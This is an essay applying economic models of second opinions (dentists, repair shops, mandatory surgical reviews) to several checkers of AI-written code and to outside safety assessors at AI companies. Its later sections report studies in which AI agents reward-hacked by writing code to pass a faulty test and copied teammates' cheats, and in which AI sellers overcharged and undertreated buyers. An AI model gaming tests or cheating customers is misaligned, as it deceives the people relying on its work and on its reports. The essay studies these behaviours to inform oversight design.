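A better predictor of overtreatment was how busy the dentist was. Dentists who recommended fillings could offer an appointment in about 6 working days on average, compared with about 10 for the rest. This fits the idea that dentists with empty slots try to fill them, and it resembles Chiu and Karni's theory, in which an idle garage has the most to gain from exaggerating. Another possible explanation is that bad dentists have fewer patients and make more mistakes.

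Dentists who displayed their price level in the practice, as Swiss rules require, were about 16 percentage points less likely to recommend a filling. Gottschalk and colleagues suggest that some dentists follow rules, including the treatment guidelines, more than others do, so displaying a price probably didn't itself make anyone honest. How high the prices were made no clear difference. On ordinary visits, the patient was also treated better when he wore a suit, which is surprising if dentists exaggerate most to patients who can afford it.

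Honest mistakes could explain some of the fillings, but mistakes alone wouldn't explain why the recommendations varied with the patient's clothes. A dentist who really believes a tooth needs filling won't change his mind because somebody else will look at the x-ray.

Even if the signal did nothing, a real second opinion could still have been worth buying. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate when, using the same condition that made car owners indifferent about checking in the fixed-price market. Another checkup costs about 93 francs, and the next dentist also has a 28 percent chance of exaggerating. A patient told he needs a 535-franc treatment should therefore get a second opinion if fewer than 47 percent of patients like him need it. If he values the time and trouble of another visit at 50 francs, the limit falls to 32 percent.

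### Customers who already have a diagnosis

For *On the value of second opinions*, Bindra, Kerschbamer and colleagues (2021) had seven young men take broken computers to 103 repair shops in four German cities. The researchers had destroyed both memory modules in each computer with high voltage so that it wouldn't start. They estimated that a fair price for the repair was about 194 euros. A replacement computer would have cost about 750 euros.

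Some of the men said only that they had bought the computer used and that it didn't start. Others added that they wanted a second opinion. Some of these men said another shop had found a hardware problem, which was true but vague, and the rest said another shop had found one that couldn't be repaired, which was wrong. The table leaves out two shops that turned out to handle only software.

| What the customer said about another shop | Shops | Computers repaired | Average price of a successful repair, in euros |
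|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 33 | 76% | 189 |
| It found a hardware problem | 34 | 68% | 212 |
| It found a hardware problem that couldn't be repaired | 34 | 79% | 242 |

Mentioning another shop didn't significantly change the chance of a repair. With the last two rows combined, customers who mentioned another shop paid about 20 percent more, a significant difference.

Bindra and colleagues think most of the failed repairs came from a lack of skill, since almost anyone in Germany can open a computer repair shop. That would explain why the repair rate didn't change. A shop that doesn't know how to find the fault won't find it just because a competitor has already tried.

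They offer two explanations for the higher prices: a customer who has already been to another shop will probably accept whatever the second one says, or he reveals his inexperience, especially if he repeats a wrong diagnosis. The second explanation fits slightly better, because prices rose significantly only when the first diagnosis was wrong. But a shop could also have reasoned that a man who expects to spend 750 euros on a new computer won't object to a repair bill of 242 euros. Each group had about 25 successful repairs, which is too few to tell these explanations apart.

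### Getting a second opinion without mentioning it

A customer doesn't have to frighten an expert into honesty to benefit from a second opinion. He can also collect two answers and pick the better one. In *Reveal it or Conceal it* (2020), a longer working paper, Bindra and colleagues use their results to estimate what three strategies would cost a customer on average:

| Strategy | Expected cost, in euros |
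|---|---|
| Go to one shop and follow its advice | 277 |
| Go to one shop, mention another shop's diagnosis and follow the advice | 347 |
| Go to two shops, tell neither about the other and take the cheaper offer | 223 |

These figures include diagnosis fees and the cost of a new computer where a shop recommends one, but not the customer's time.

Most of the benefit of the third strategy comes from not replacing a computer that could be repaired. Picking the cheaper of two repair quotes saves only about 27 euros on average, less than the 38-euro fee for another diagnosis. But four of the 33 shops in the first group wrongly said that the computer couldn't be repaired, and a customer who asks two shops is much less likely to act on that advice. The estimate is rough because it rests on so few cases.

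### One customer's search and everyone's search

These two studies measure how an expert treats one customer who mentions a second opinion. The theory that second opinions keep experts honest is about markets where experts expect many customers to seek one, whether or not anybody mentions it. The studies therefore mostly don't test the theory, though their results can seem to contradict it.

In the fixed-price market, the garage doesn't know whether an owner who says nothing will accept an exaggerated recommendation, so it guesses from how owners usually behave. If owners in general become more willing to leave, the garage has more reason to be honest with all of them, including those who would never check.

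Suppose one owner tells a garage that she has already been to another. In the model, owners accept the second "engine" diagnosis they hear, so the garage's best strategy is to lie to her. The higher prices in the German repair shops are roughly what the theory predicts when a customer reveals that she is on her second visit.

The dental result is harder to reconcile with the theory. In theory, a dentist has less reason to lie to a patient who says another diagnosis is on its way, because the patient is likely to find out. But the other dentists were on a website and couldn't fill his teeth, so they weren't competing for the work. The dentist may also have thought he could explain away a different diagnosis from someone who had seen only the x-ray.

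In both studies, even customers who said nothing could go elsewhere. If experts knew that some customers do this, any honesty the threat produces was already present in the ordinary visits, and the comparison shows only the added effect of speaking up. Neither study includes a market without second opinions, which Mimra and colleagues used as their baseline in the laboratory.

In the dental study, Gottschalk and colleagues come closest to a market-wide comparison when they compare overtreatment with the number of dentists nearby. If patients search more where it is easy to find another dentist, and this keeps dentists honest, overtreatment should be lower in those places. They find no clear relationship. This is only weak evidence, because having many dentists nearby doesn't mean that patients visit more than one, and areas with many dentists also differ in other ways.

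### When every patient has to get a second opinion

Programs that require a second opinion before surgery come closer to the theory, because every surgeon they cover expects a check. American insurers and employers adopted many of them in the 1970s and 1980s. Sarvary reproduces figures that *Business Week* published in 1985 from one company, Owens-Illinois:

| Operation | Proposals that the second doctor opposed | Share opposed |
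|---|---|---|
| Varicose vein | 3 of 6 | 50% |
| Breast | 9 of 23 | 39% |
| Back | 11 of 29 | 38% |
| Bunion | 8 of 22 | 36% |
| Knee | 16 of 58 | 28% |
| Prostate | 3 of 17 | 18% |
| Hysterectomy | 9 of 53 | 17% |
| Gall bladder | 3 of 25 | 12% |
| Tonsils and adenoids | 5 of 43 | 12% |
| Dilation and curettage | 3 of 43 | 7% |
| Cataract | 3 of 52 | 6% |
| Hernia | 2 of 39 | 5% |
| Nose | 1 of 25 | 4% |
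| All | 76 of 435 | 17% |

Honest mistakes could produce the 17 percent figure, so it does not show that 17 percent of these operations were unnecessary. If surgeons were right nine times in ten, like the honest garages in the earlier example, and half of all patients needed an operation, second surgeons would oppose 18 percent of the operations proposed. Half of the operations they opposed would be necessary.

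Patients' later decisions don't show which surgeon was right either. In *Second Surgical Opinion Programs*, a study of 5,601 consultations, the second surgeon did not confirm the need for surgery in 9 percent of cases, and 62 percent of those patients had no operation in the next two years. Some of those who went without surgery may have needed it. Agreement between surgeons doesn't prove that surgery was needed, since two surgeons with the same training can both be too quick to operate.

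Surgeons may propose fewer operations when they know that someone will review them. Officials call this the sentinel effect. It matters most for the theory, and counting disagreements also misses it. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *State Evaluation of Medicaid Mandatory Second Surgical Opinion Programs*, a US government report from the early 1990s on the public insurance program for people with low incomes, uses the effect to explain why early mandatory programs worked. An early evaluation found that a mandatory program in Massachusetts had cut operations by 20 percent. Voluntary programs didn't save money, because few patients used them.

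In theory, a mandate can make customers keep checking honest experts, which they won't do on their own. If the law made every owner who hears "engine" visit a second garage, garages could stay honest. The average owner in the running example would then spend 395 dollars, slightly less than the 399 she spends when garages exaggerate occasionally.

But the mandate wouldn't guarantee this. If every garage lied, half of all visits by owners with minor problems would be second visits, where a lie always succeeds. So lying would still be profitable, and owners would spend 560 dollars on average. A second adviser who isn't allowed to do the repair would avoid this problem.

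The later American results were less encouraging than those from Massachusetts, and the HHS Office of Inspector General concluded that they didn't justify requiring such programs in every state. Michigan ended its program in 1990, after 11 years. Half of the patients whose second surgeon didn't confirm the need for an operation had it anyway, and a separate hospital review found only about 3 percent of the operations it examined to be unnecessary. Michigan officials thought that surgeons had changed their habits since the program began, partly because they had got used to being reviewed. If so, the program may have looked useless by the end because it had already reduced unnecessary surgery. But disagreement would also be rare if second surgeons approved everything, or if there had never been much unnecessary surgery.

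Lindsey and Newhouse (1990) reviewed the research on these programs and found that every study had at least one serious gap, such as no proper control group or too short a follow-up. They concluded that the programs' value was still an open question.

The best evidence comes from a later randomized trial, *Mandatory second opinion to reduce rates of unnecessary caesarean sections* (Althabe, Belizan and colleagues, 2004). The trial matched hospitals in pairs across five Latin American countries. In each pair, one hospital required a second opinion before every non-emergency caesarean and the other carried on as usual. The 34 hospitals that completed the trial handled about 149,000 deliveries.

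The policy lowered the caesarean rate by 7.3 percent relative to the other hospitals, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.2 to 14.5. Althabe and colleagues had hoped for 25 percent. The reduction came from caesareans that doctors decided on during labor. *Maternity service organisational interventions that aim to reduce caesarean section*, a systematic review, found no difference in planned caesareans.

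Every doctor in the hospitals with the policy had to expect a check, a condition that studies using mystery shoppers can't create. But a woman in labor can hardly switch providers, so the trial is better evidence about review than about competition for customers. It is also unclear from the overall caesarean rate whether doctors proposed fewer caesareans or their colleagues talked them out of more of the ones they proposed.

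The trial gives better evidence of overtreatment than a count of disagreements could, because mothers and babies did about as well in the hospitals that performed fewer caesareans. This suggests that the avoided operations were unnecessary.

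## Which results carry over to several checkers of an AI system's work?

Suppose a bakery owner who can't read code asks an AI agent to write a program that calculates her staff's pay. Before she uses it, two AI reviewers and a freelance programmer each check it and pass or reject it. Even if all three pass it and it runs, she doesn't know whether it gets overtime right, and if one of them wants a rewrite, she can't tell whether the program needs one. Her position is much like that of a car owner at a garage, and each part of the economic models has some counterpart in her case.

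| In the economic models | In the bakery owner's case |
|---|---|
| Customer | The owner, who can't judge the code |
| Expert | The agent that writes the program, and each of the three checkers |
| Exaggerated recommendation | Calling for a rewrite of code that works |
| Undertreatment | Making a small fix, or none, when the program has a serious error |
| Search cost | The price and delay of one more review, and the trouble of making sense of it |
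| Price | The programmer's fee; for AI, perhaps training reward |
| Liability | Whoever pays if wages come out wrong, which is often the owner herself |
| Diagnostic effort | The programmer's time; for AI, the computing budget |
| Hidden search history | Whether a checker knows that others have checked or will check, and what they found |

### Checkers who don't sell the repair

A garage exaggerates a car's problems because it also sells the repair. A reviewer who only passes or rejects code doesn't sell the fix, and neither does the separate adviser whom Emons recommends, so most results about markups and overcharging don't apply to reviewers. Those results apply better to the company that provides the coding agent, if it charges by computation and so earns more from a long rewrite than from a short fix.

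Some reviewers do carry out the repair, and they can do harmful work without a motive. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, gave 116 programming problems to two AI models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex GPT-5.5. One model wrote a program, and then the same model or the other one reviewed it and wrote the final version. The reviewer couldn't run the code. Hidden tests showed which programs were correct.

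| Writer | Reviewer | Correct before review | Wrong programs fixed | Correct programs broken | Correct after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Claude | 83 | 26 | 5 | 104 |
| Codex | Codex | 83 | 21 | 6 | 98 |
| Claude | Claude | 106 | 3 | 3 | 106 |
| Claude | Codex | 106 | 3 | 13 | 96 |

Claude's reviews helped Codex a great deal, while Codex's reviews made Claude's programs worse. Only 10 of Claude's programs were wrong to begin with, so Codex had 10 it could fix and 106 it could break. A reviewer who rewrites the work helps only if

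(share of drafts that are wrong) × (chance of fixing a wrong one) > (share that are right) × (chance of breaking a right one).

For Codex reviewing Claude, the left side is 3/116, or about 3 percent, and the right side is 13/116, or about 11 percent. As writers improve, the left side shrinks, and a reviewer has to be more careful not to break things.

Here, getting a second opinion was no better than going straight to the better expert, and it cost more. Claude alone solved 106 problems at about 23 cents each, while Codex with Claude as its reviewer solved 104 at about 44 cents each.

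A reviewer who only comments can still make the work worse if the writer believes a mistaken criticism. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) documents AI agents spoiling correct work after someone wrongly accuses them of an error, and calls this "false responsibility".

### What stands in for payment

The closest thing an AI reviewer has to a fee is the reward used in training, when developers score a model's answers and adjust the model to make high-scoring behavior more common. A reviewer rewarded for every error it reports will probably exaggerate, and one rewarded for approving work will probably miss errors.

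A garage that notices more customers walking out can start lying less the next day, but a released AI model stays the same until someone retrains it or changes its input. In some equilibria, exaggeration settles at exactly the rate that keeps customers indifferent, which requires both sides to keep adjusting. Nothing in the bakery owner's single job causes that adjustment, so these equilibria could at most describe what happens over many rounds of training.

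Instructions change an AI system's behavior faster than training does. Two sets of experiments show how much an AI seller's honesty depends on its stated goal. Both put language models in the seller's role in a credence-goods market. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a later study by Erlei and Meub (2026), *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, used GPT-5.1. In both, four sellers compete for four buyers, and each buyer has an even chance of needing the major treatment. A repair that works is worth 10 to the buyer, the two treatments cost the seller 2 and 6, and a buyer who stays out of the market gets 1.60. Neither study tests second opinions, because buyers must stay with the first seller they choose.

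Erlei and Meub simulated 600 one-shot markets. With neither liability nor verifiability, sellers without a stated goal always planned to undertreat and overcharge, as did sellers told to maximize their own payoff. Telling sellers to care only about fairness, or only about the total payoff of both sides, removed most of the cheating.

Repeated dealings didn't reliably help. Over 16 rounds, sellers without such goals mostly kept cheating, and AI buyers kept visiting them as long as prices were low. When sellers were self-interested, the four buyers together earned 55 if they could recognize sellers from earlier rounds and 160 if they couldn't. They would have earned 102 if they had all stayed away. When sellers had no stated goal, recognition raised buyers' earnings from 103 to 184. An AI system that shops for opinions on someone's behalf may therefore not punish a bad expert as the economic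 models assume.

The experiments with Claude cast doubt on the benchmark's assumption that a seller who earns the same from both treatments will pick the right one. In one version with human buyers, Claude had data from earlier markets between humans and was told to care only about the seller's earnings. It posted prices of 4 and 8, which gave it a markup of 2 on either treatment, and then chose the minor treatment for everyone. About two thirds of the buyers had gone to such a seller. Human sellers in the same study were much more honest, and only 15 to 20 percent overcharged.

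In another version, human sellers could choose the goal of an AI model that acted for them. When buyers could see that goal, sellers who chose to maximize everyone's total payoff won customers from selfish sellers, and the markets worked well even without liability or verifiability. This gain disappeared when the goals were hidden. The bakery owner may therefore learn more from seeing a reviewer's instructions than from knowing how many competitors the reviewer has.

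AI agents can treat even a remark about how their work will be judged as a goal. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems in which one test was faulty, so that correct code failed it. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. Among agents that had no earlier work to look at, 4 of 68 cheated. When the instructions also stated that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, though nobody paid or retrained them.

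Diagnostic effort corresponds to an AI model's computing budget, which determines how long it can work on a problem. In Pesendorfer and Wolinsky's market, effort always finds the fault. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026), higher effort settings led AI agents to check more, but this didn't reliably improve their results. Agents also may not need a reward to check. On some tasks in *SWE-Proof* (2026), they could choose whether to use a tool that verifies proofs about code, and they used it in every run.

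The freelance programmer fits the economic models more closely, since she earns a fee and has a reputation to protect. Protecting that reputation could lead her to turn down useful help. In the online markets Erlei and Meub (2024) ran for *Reputation-Driven Adoption and Avoidance of Algorithmic Decision Aids in Credence Goods Markets*, skilled experts who could build a reputation were less likely than unskilled ones to pay for an algorithmic aid, and doing without it was a way to look skilled.

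### Another query is cheap, but another opinion may not be

In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026), a separate AI critic raised the average cost of a coding task by at most 25 percent and improved accuracy by about 4 to 10 percentage points. Extra critics or rounds of review improved accuracy by at most a further 3.5 points on one of the two coding benchmarks.

Cheap visits can make garages less honest by reducing their profit on honest work, but AI reviewers have no such profit to lose. However, a cheap second opinion may come from a copy of the first reviewer. The table below is for AI reviewers that each miss 20 percent of serious errors. In the middle column, different reviewers' misses are unrelated. In the last column, half of the misses are errors that every copy of the model misses, and the rest happen by chance.

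| Number of reviewers | All miss an error, if misses are unrelated | All miss an error, if they share a blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10% |
| 10 | almost 0% | 10% |

When the copies share a blind spot, the second is useful but the third adds almost nothing. A human checker with different blind spots could help more. If the freelance programmer misses 40 percent of errors, and her misses are unrelated to the AI reviewer's, together they miss 8 percent.

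These figures are invented, but AI models do share many mistakes, even when they come from different developers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), when several models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4 percent of questions, but that answer did not always win the vote.

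Forecasts show a similar pattern. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), models make more similar mistakes when they are more accurate or come from the same developer. If that continues, more accurate reviewers will miss fewer errors, but adding a second reviewer will help less.

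Shared mistakes undermine Pesendorfer and Wolinsky's result that two matching diagnoses prove both experts were careful. Suppose two AI models answer 100 questions. Both are right on 80, only one is right on 10 (five each), and both are wrong on 10. If they give the same wrong answer to 87 percent of the questions they both get wrong, they agree on about 89 questions, and 80 of those answers are right. Each model alone is right 85 percent of the time, so their agreement raises the owner's confidence only from 85 to about 90 percent.

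Those studies tested answers and forecasts, but *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) gathers evidence closer to code review. It includes a study in which the errors of AI-written checks clustered while human errors were widely spread. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Two fresh reviews by the same model found 42.7 percent of the errors. One fresh review by that model and one by a different developer's model together found 56.7 percent.

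The gain may have come from GPT-5.4, the strongest outside model, being a better reviewer rather than from independence. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 didn't do significantly worse than the mixed pair, and a cheaper outside model did no better than the original model reviewing its own work. Song's records of the same-model reviews are also incomplete, which is another reason for caution.

Giving reviewers different jobs is another way to make their opinions less alike. In *Multi-Agent Code Verification via Information Theory* (2025), agents that each looked for a different type of bug overlapped little, with correlations of 0.05 to 0.25, and together caught 76.1 percent of the bugs in 99 samples of code. The overlap was low partly because the agents were looking for different things. The bakery owner could still do the same by asking one reviewer to check the tax rules and another to check what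 happens when someone works past midnight.

### When checkers can see what others found

A garage that knows it is giving a second opinion has more reason to lie. Knowing the earlier verdicts can also make an AI reviewer's opinion less useful, because the reviewer may simply agree with them.

In *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Shehata and Li (2026) ran 22,500 trials in which a model worked on a problem, in most cases after seeing simulated reviewers endorse a wrong answer. With two such reviewers, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 100 to 43 percent on one set of tasks and from 98 to 9 percent on another. Gemini 3.1 Pro was less affected, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never adopted the wrong answer. Reviewers from the model's own family had more influence than a mixed group.

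Models don't defer to everyone. *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (2026) describes agents that estimated figures in an audit and then faced challenges from different people. Challenges from a peer changed some estimates in 11 of 12 setups, as did challenges from an outside reviewer. Pressure from the client's finance chief never led the GPT-6, Opus or Sonnet agents to lower an estimate. These agents resisted someone with an obvious stake in the result, but that doesn't protect them from a colleague who is honestly mistaken.

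Vaid's agents could also pick up cheating from each other's work. Some shared a record of teammates' submissions and whether the tests had accepted them. When the record contained an accepted cheat, 94 percent of agents cheated, compared with 4 percent when it contained only honest work. Models differed a great deal here too, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat.

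Adding a good reviewer didn't stop the cheating. An AI reviewer that read the code approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing the cheat in the record, where it was almost always marked as rejected. In another experiment, a note saying that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance reduced copying from 96 to 68 percent. Warnings from honest agents worked better, at least where the record hadn't marked the cheat as accepted. After one agent cheated, 61 of 80 agents did the same if they saw no warning, 12 if they saw one and 2 if they saw two.

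The habit of cheating could carry over to new work. Within one conversation, 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat again on a new problem, compared with 32 percent of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39 percent. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. But none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem.

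These agents were writing code, so the experiments don't show that a reviewer would start passing bad work because another reviewer had. The agents may also have copied partly because every correct program failed the faulty test, which left a teammate's cheat as the only working example of how to pass. Still, agents with a shared record can see a cheat succeed and copy it, which no garage in the economic models does with a rival's lie. That is a good reason to give each checker the work without the other checkers' verdicts or past submissions.

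### Do checkers do less when someone else will check?

There is very little direct evidence about AI checkers. In *They'll Verify. They Just Won't Act* (2026), AI checkers blocked 41 percent of cases when working alone and 30 percent when part of a chain, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.25). Shehata and Li use the term "bystander effect", but they measured whether a model gives in to a wrong answer it has already seen, not whether it does less work because somebody else will check later.

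The evidence on people is also indirect. In *Does Working With Robots Make Humans Slack Off?*, Dietlind Helene Cymek, who studies how people work in teams, describes earlier work in which two pilots who monitored a cockpit together each reduced their effort. *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) reports a later experiment in which 44 people looked for defects on circuit boards. Those who received boards that a robot had already inspected found fewer defects than those who worked alone. The researchers pointed out to Robohub, in *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks*, that loafing is hard to reproduce in a laboratory because people know that someone is watching.

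But the robot checked first, while the bakery owner's programmer might relax because an AI reviewer will check after her. Theory gives less reason to expect her to relax if the reviewer can expose her mistakes. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, a study of pairs of human inspectors, predicted that only the second inspector would loaf, because the second could judge the first one's work. No published experiment appears to test whether people do less when they know an AI system will check after them.

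Gans (2026) argues in *Designing AI-Augmented Peer Review* that a later AI check could change what people look at. If reviewers of a scientific paper know which issues an AI report will cover, they may investigate different ones, even if they never see the report before finishing. That could be useful if the AI is good at assessing the issues it covers, and harmful if it isn't.

AI can also make it easier to do a review badly. In the model in *Buying the Right to Monitor* (2026), reviewers can decline a paper, review it properly or let AI do the work. As AI improves, some reviewers who would have declined accept and let AI do the work, so there are more reviewers but their average effort falls. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that when the consequences of missing a defect in code feel remote, a shallow review is the rational choice even for someone who means to be careful.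 It recommends making claims about code easy to check, because people engage more when verification takes less effort.

### The case against the comparison

A critic could argue that this stretches the economic models too far. Mechanics exaggerate to make money, but an AI reviewer doesn't earn any, and its developer can retrain it if it performs badly. Software is also easier to test than a diagnosis. The bakery owner can run last year's hours through the program and compare the results with what she paid. Most of the models also assume away the most serious weakness of AI reviewers, which is that they share mistakes.

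This is a good argument against carrying over the results about prices. The results on undercutting, equal markups and how search costs affect profits are about firms that sell treatment, and there is no reason to expect them to hold for AI reviewers. The argument also weakens any prediction that an AI reviewer will lie at a particular rate.

The results about information carry over because they don't depend on anyone's motives. Honest reviewers who make mistakes will sometimes disagree, as honest garages do, and the owner won't know which one to believe. She also can't avoid mistakes by asking until she gets the answer she hopes for. If a reviewer wrongly passes a faulty program one time in ten, and its mistakes are independent from one run to the next, an owner who asks again after every rejection has a 41 percent chance of getting the faulty program passed within five reviews. She would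 do better to decide in advance how many reviews to get and how to combine them, much as the patient in Au's model does better by committing to a vote.

Testing on last year's hours helps, but it covers only the situations that came up then. A machine-checked proof can cover every case in a specification, but someone who can't read code may not be able to tell whether the specification describes what she wants.

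The results about effort carry over in part. They apply only if somebody responds to consequences. In the bakery owner's case, the programmer does, and so do the developers who decide how to train the AI reviewers and how much computation to give them.

### Lessons that survive, and their conditions

The lessons that follow are inferences from the economic models and the experiments above. Nobody appears to have tested them together on AI reviewers.

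Organizations should check work routinely, whether or not it looks suspicious. Car owners who trust every garage have no reason to keep checking, but an organization can make checking a rule. Suppose a coding agent gains one point in training for a shortcut nobody catches and loses four for one that is caught, and that a check catches four shortcuts in five. If a quarter of jobs get a check, a shortcut has a 20 percent chance of being caught, and the expected gain of 0.8 × 1 equals the expected loss of 0.2 × 4. Random checks on more than a quarter of jobs therefore make honesty the better strategy. Checks can catch errors without affecting the agent's training, but they discourage shortcuts only if their results feed back into it.

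Cheap reviewers should settle easy cases and refer hard ones, as garages that sell only minor repairs do. If a serious payroll error would cost the owner 1,000 dollars and the programmer charges 50 for a review that would certainly find it, the AI reviewer should refer the program to the programmer whenever it can't get the chance of such an error below 5 percent. This works only if the AI reviewer can recognize what it can't judge. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that AI agents will replace human inspection, but it concedes that an unsure human reviewer will typically say so, while a language model may silently approve the code. It recommends training AI reviewers to abstain and to give confidence estimates that match how often they are right. How they are scored also matters, because a reviewer that loses points for mistakes but not for referrals will do best by referring everything.

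Each checker should get credit for its own findings, so that it has less reason to leave the work to the others. But such credit also rewards false alarms, so somebody has to be able to confirm the findings. If a reviewer gains one point for reporting a real error and loses four for a false one, it gains on average only by reporting errors that have more than an 80 percent chance of being real. With a smaller penalty, reviewers would catch more errors but also cause more needless changes to good code.

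A checker should not be able to rely on the next one. A later check makes an expert more careful only if being caught is worse for her than an uncaught error would be. The owner could therefore keep a record of what each checker missed and use it when deciding whom to hire again. This can work for people only if they know about the record and care about the consequences. There is so little evidence that AI reviewers shirk that keeping them from relying on later checks is only a precaution, but it is an easy one, since the owner can leave the other checks out of their instructions.

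### Outside assessors in AI companies

The same problem arises on a larger scale when an AI company assesses the safety of its own systems. The public can't judge that work, so an outside assessor provides something like a second opinion.

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. It is also working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture. METR will publish its own risk assessments, which Anthropic can't veto. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks they were justified. One of Anthropic's criteria for independence is that an evaluator holds no equity in the company.

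OpenAI followed in November with agreements for four pilots, which it describes in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The assessors are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to subvert their own alignment or control, and Apollo may publicly explain the limits of its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations, which are themselves checks on its models.

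These terms give assessors more independence than an earlier arrangement did. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post about it. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside researchers employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilots as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, also concludes that the pilots fall short of the promise, though he considers the assessors credible and their investigations valuable.

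Like Emons's separate adviser, an assessor who sells no repairs has no reason to invent problems. But in the economic models the customer chooses who gives the second opinion, while in AI assessment the company under review does, so an assessor who hopes to be invited back could have a reason to go easy on it. The right to publish without a veto helps against this, as does the right to disclose the limits of the work, which lets outsiders see what the assessor wasn't able to examine.

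The four assessors also provide fewer than four opinions on any one question. Apollo and Transluce are examining different things, so they will cover more subjects and be less tempted to leave the work to each other, but the public may have only one outside opinion on each. METR works with both companies, so a flaw in its methods could cause it to miss the same problem at both. The companies' own safety staff might become more careful if the assessors' reports expose their mistakes, or less careful if they rely on the assessors to find them.
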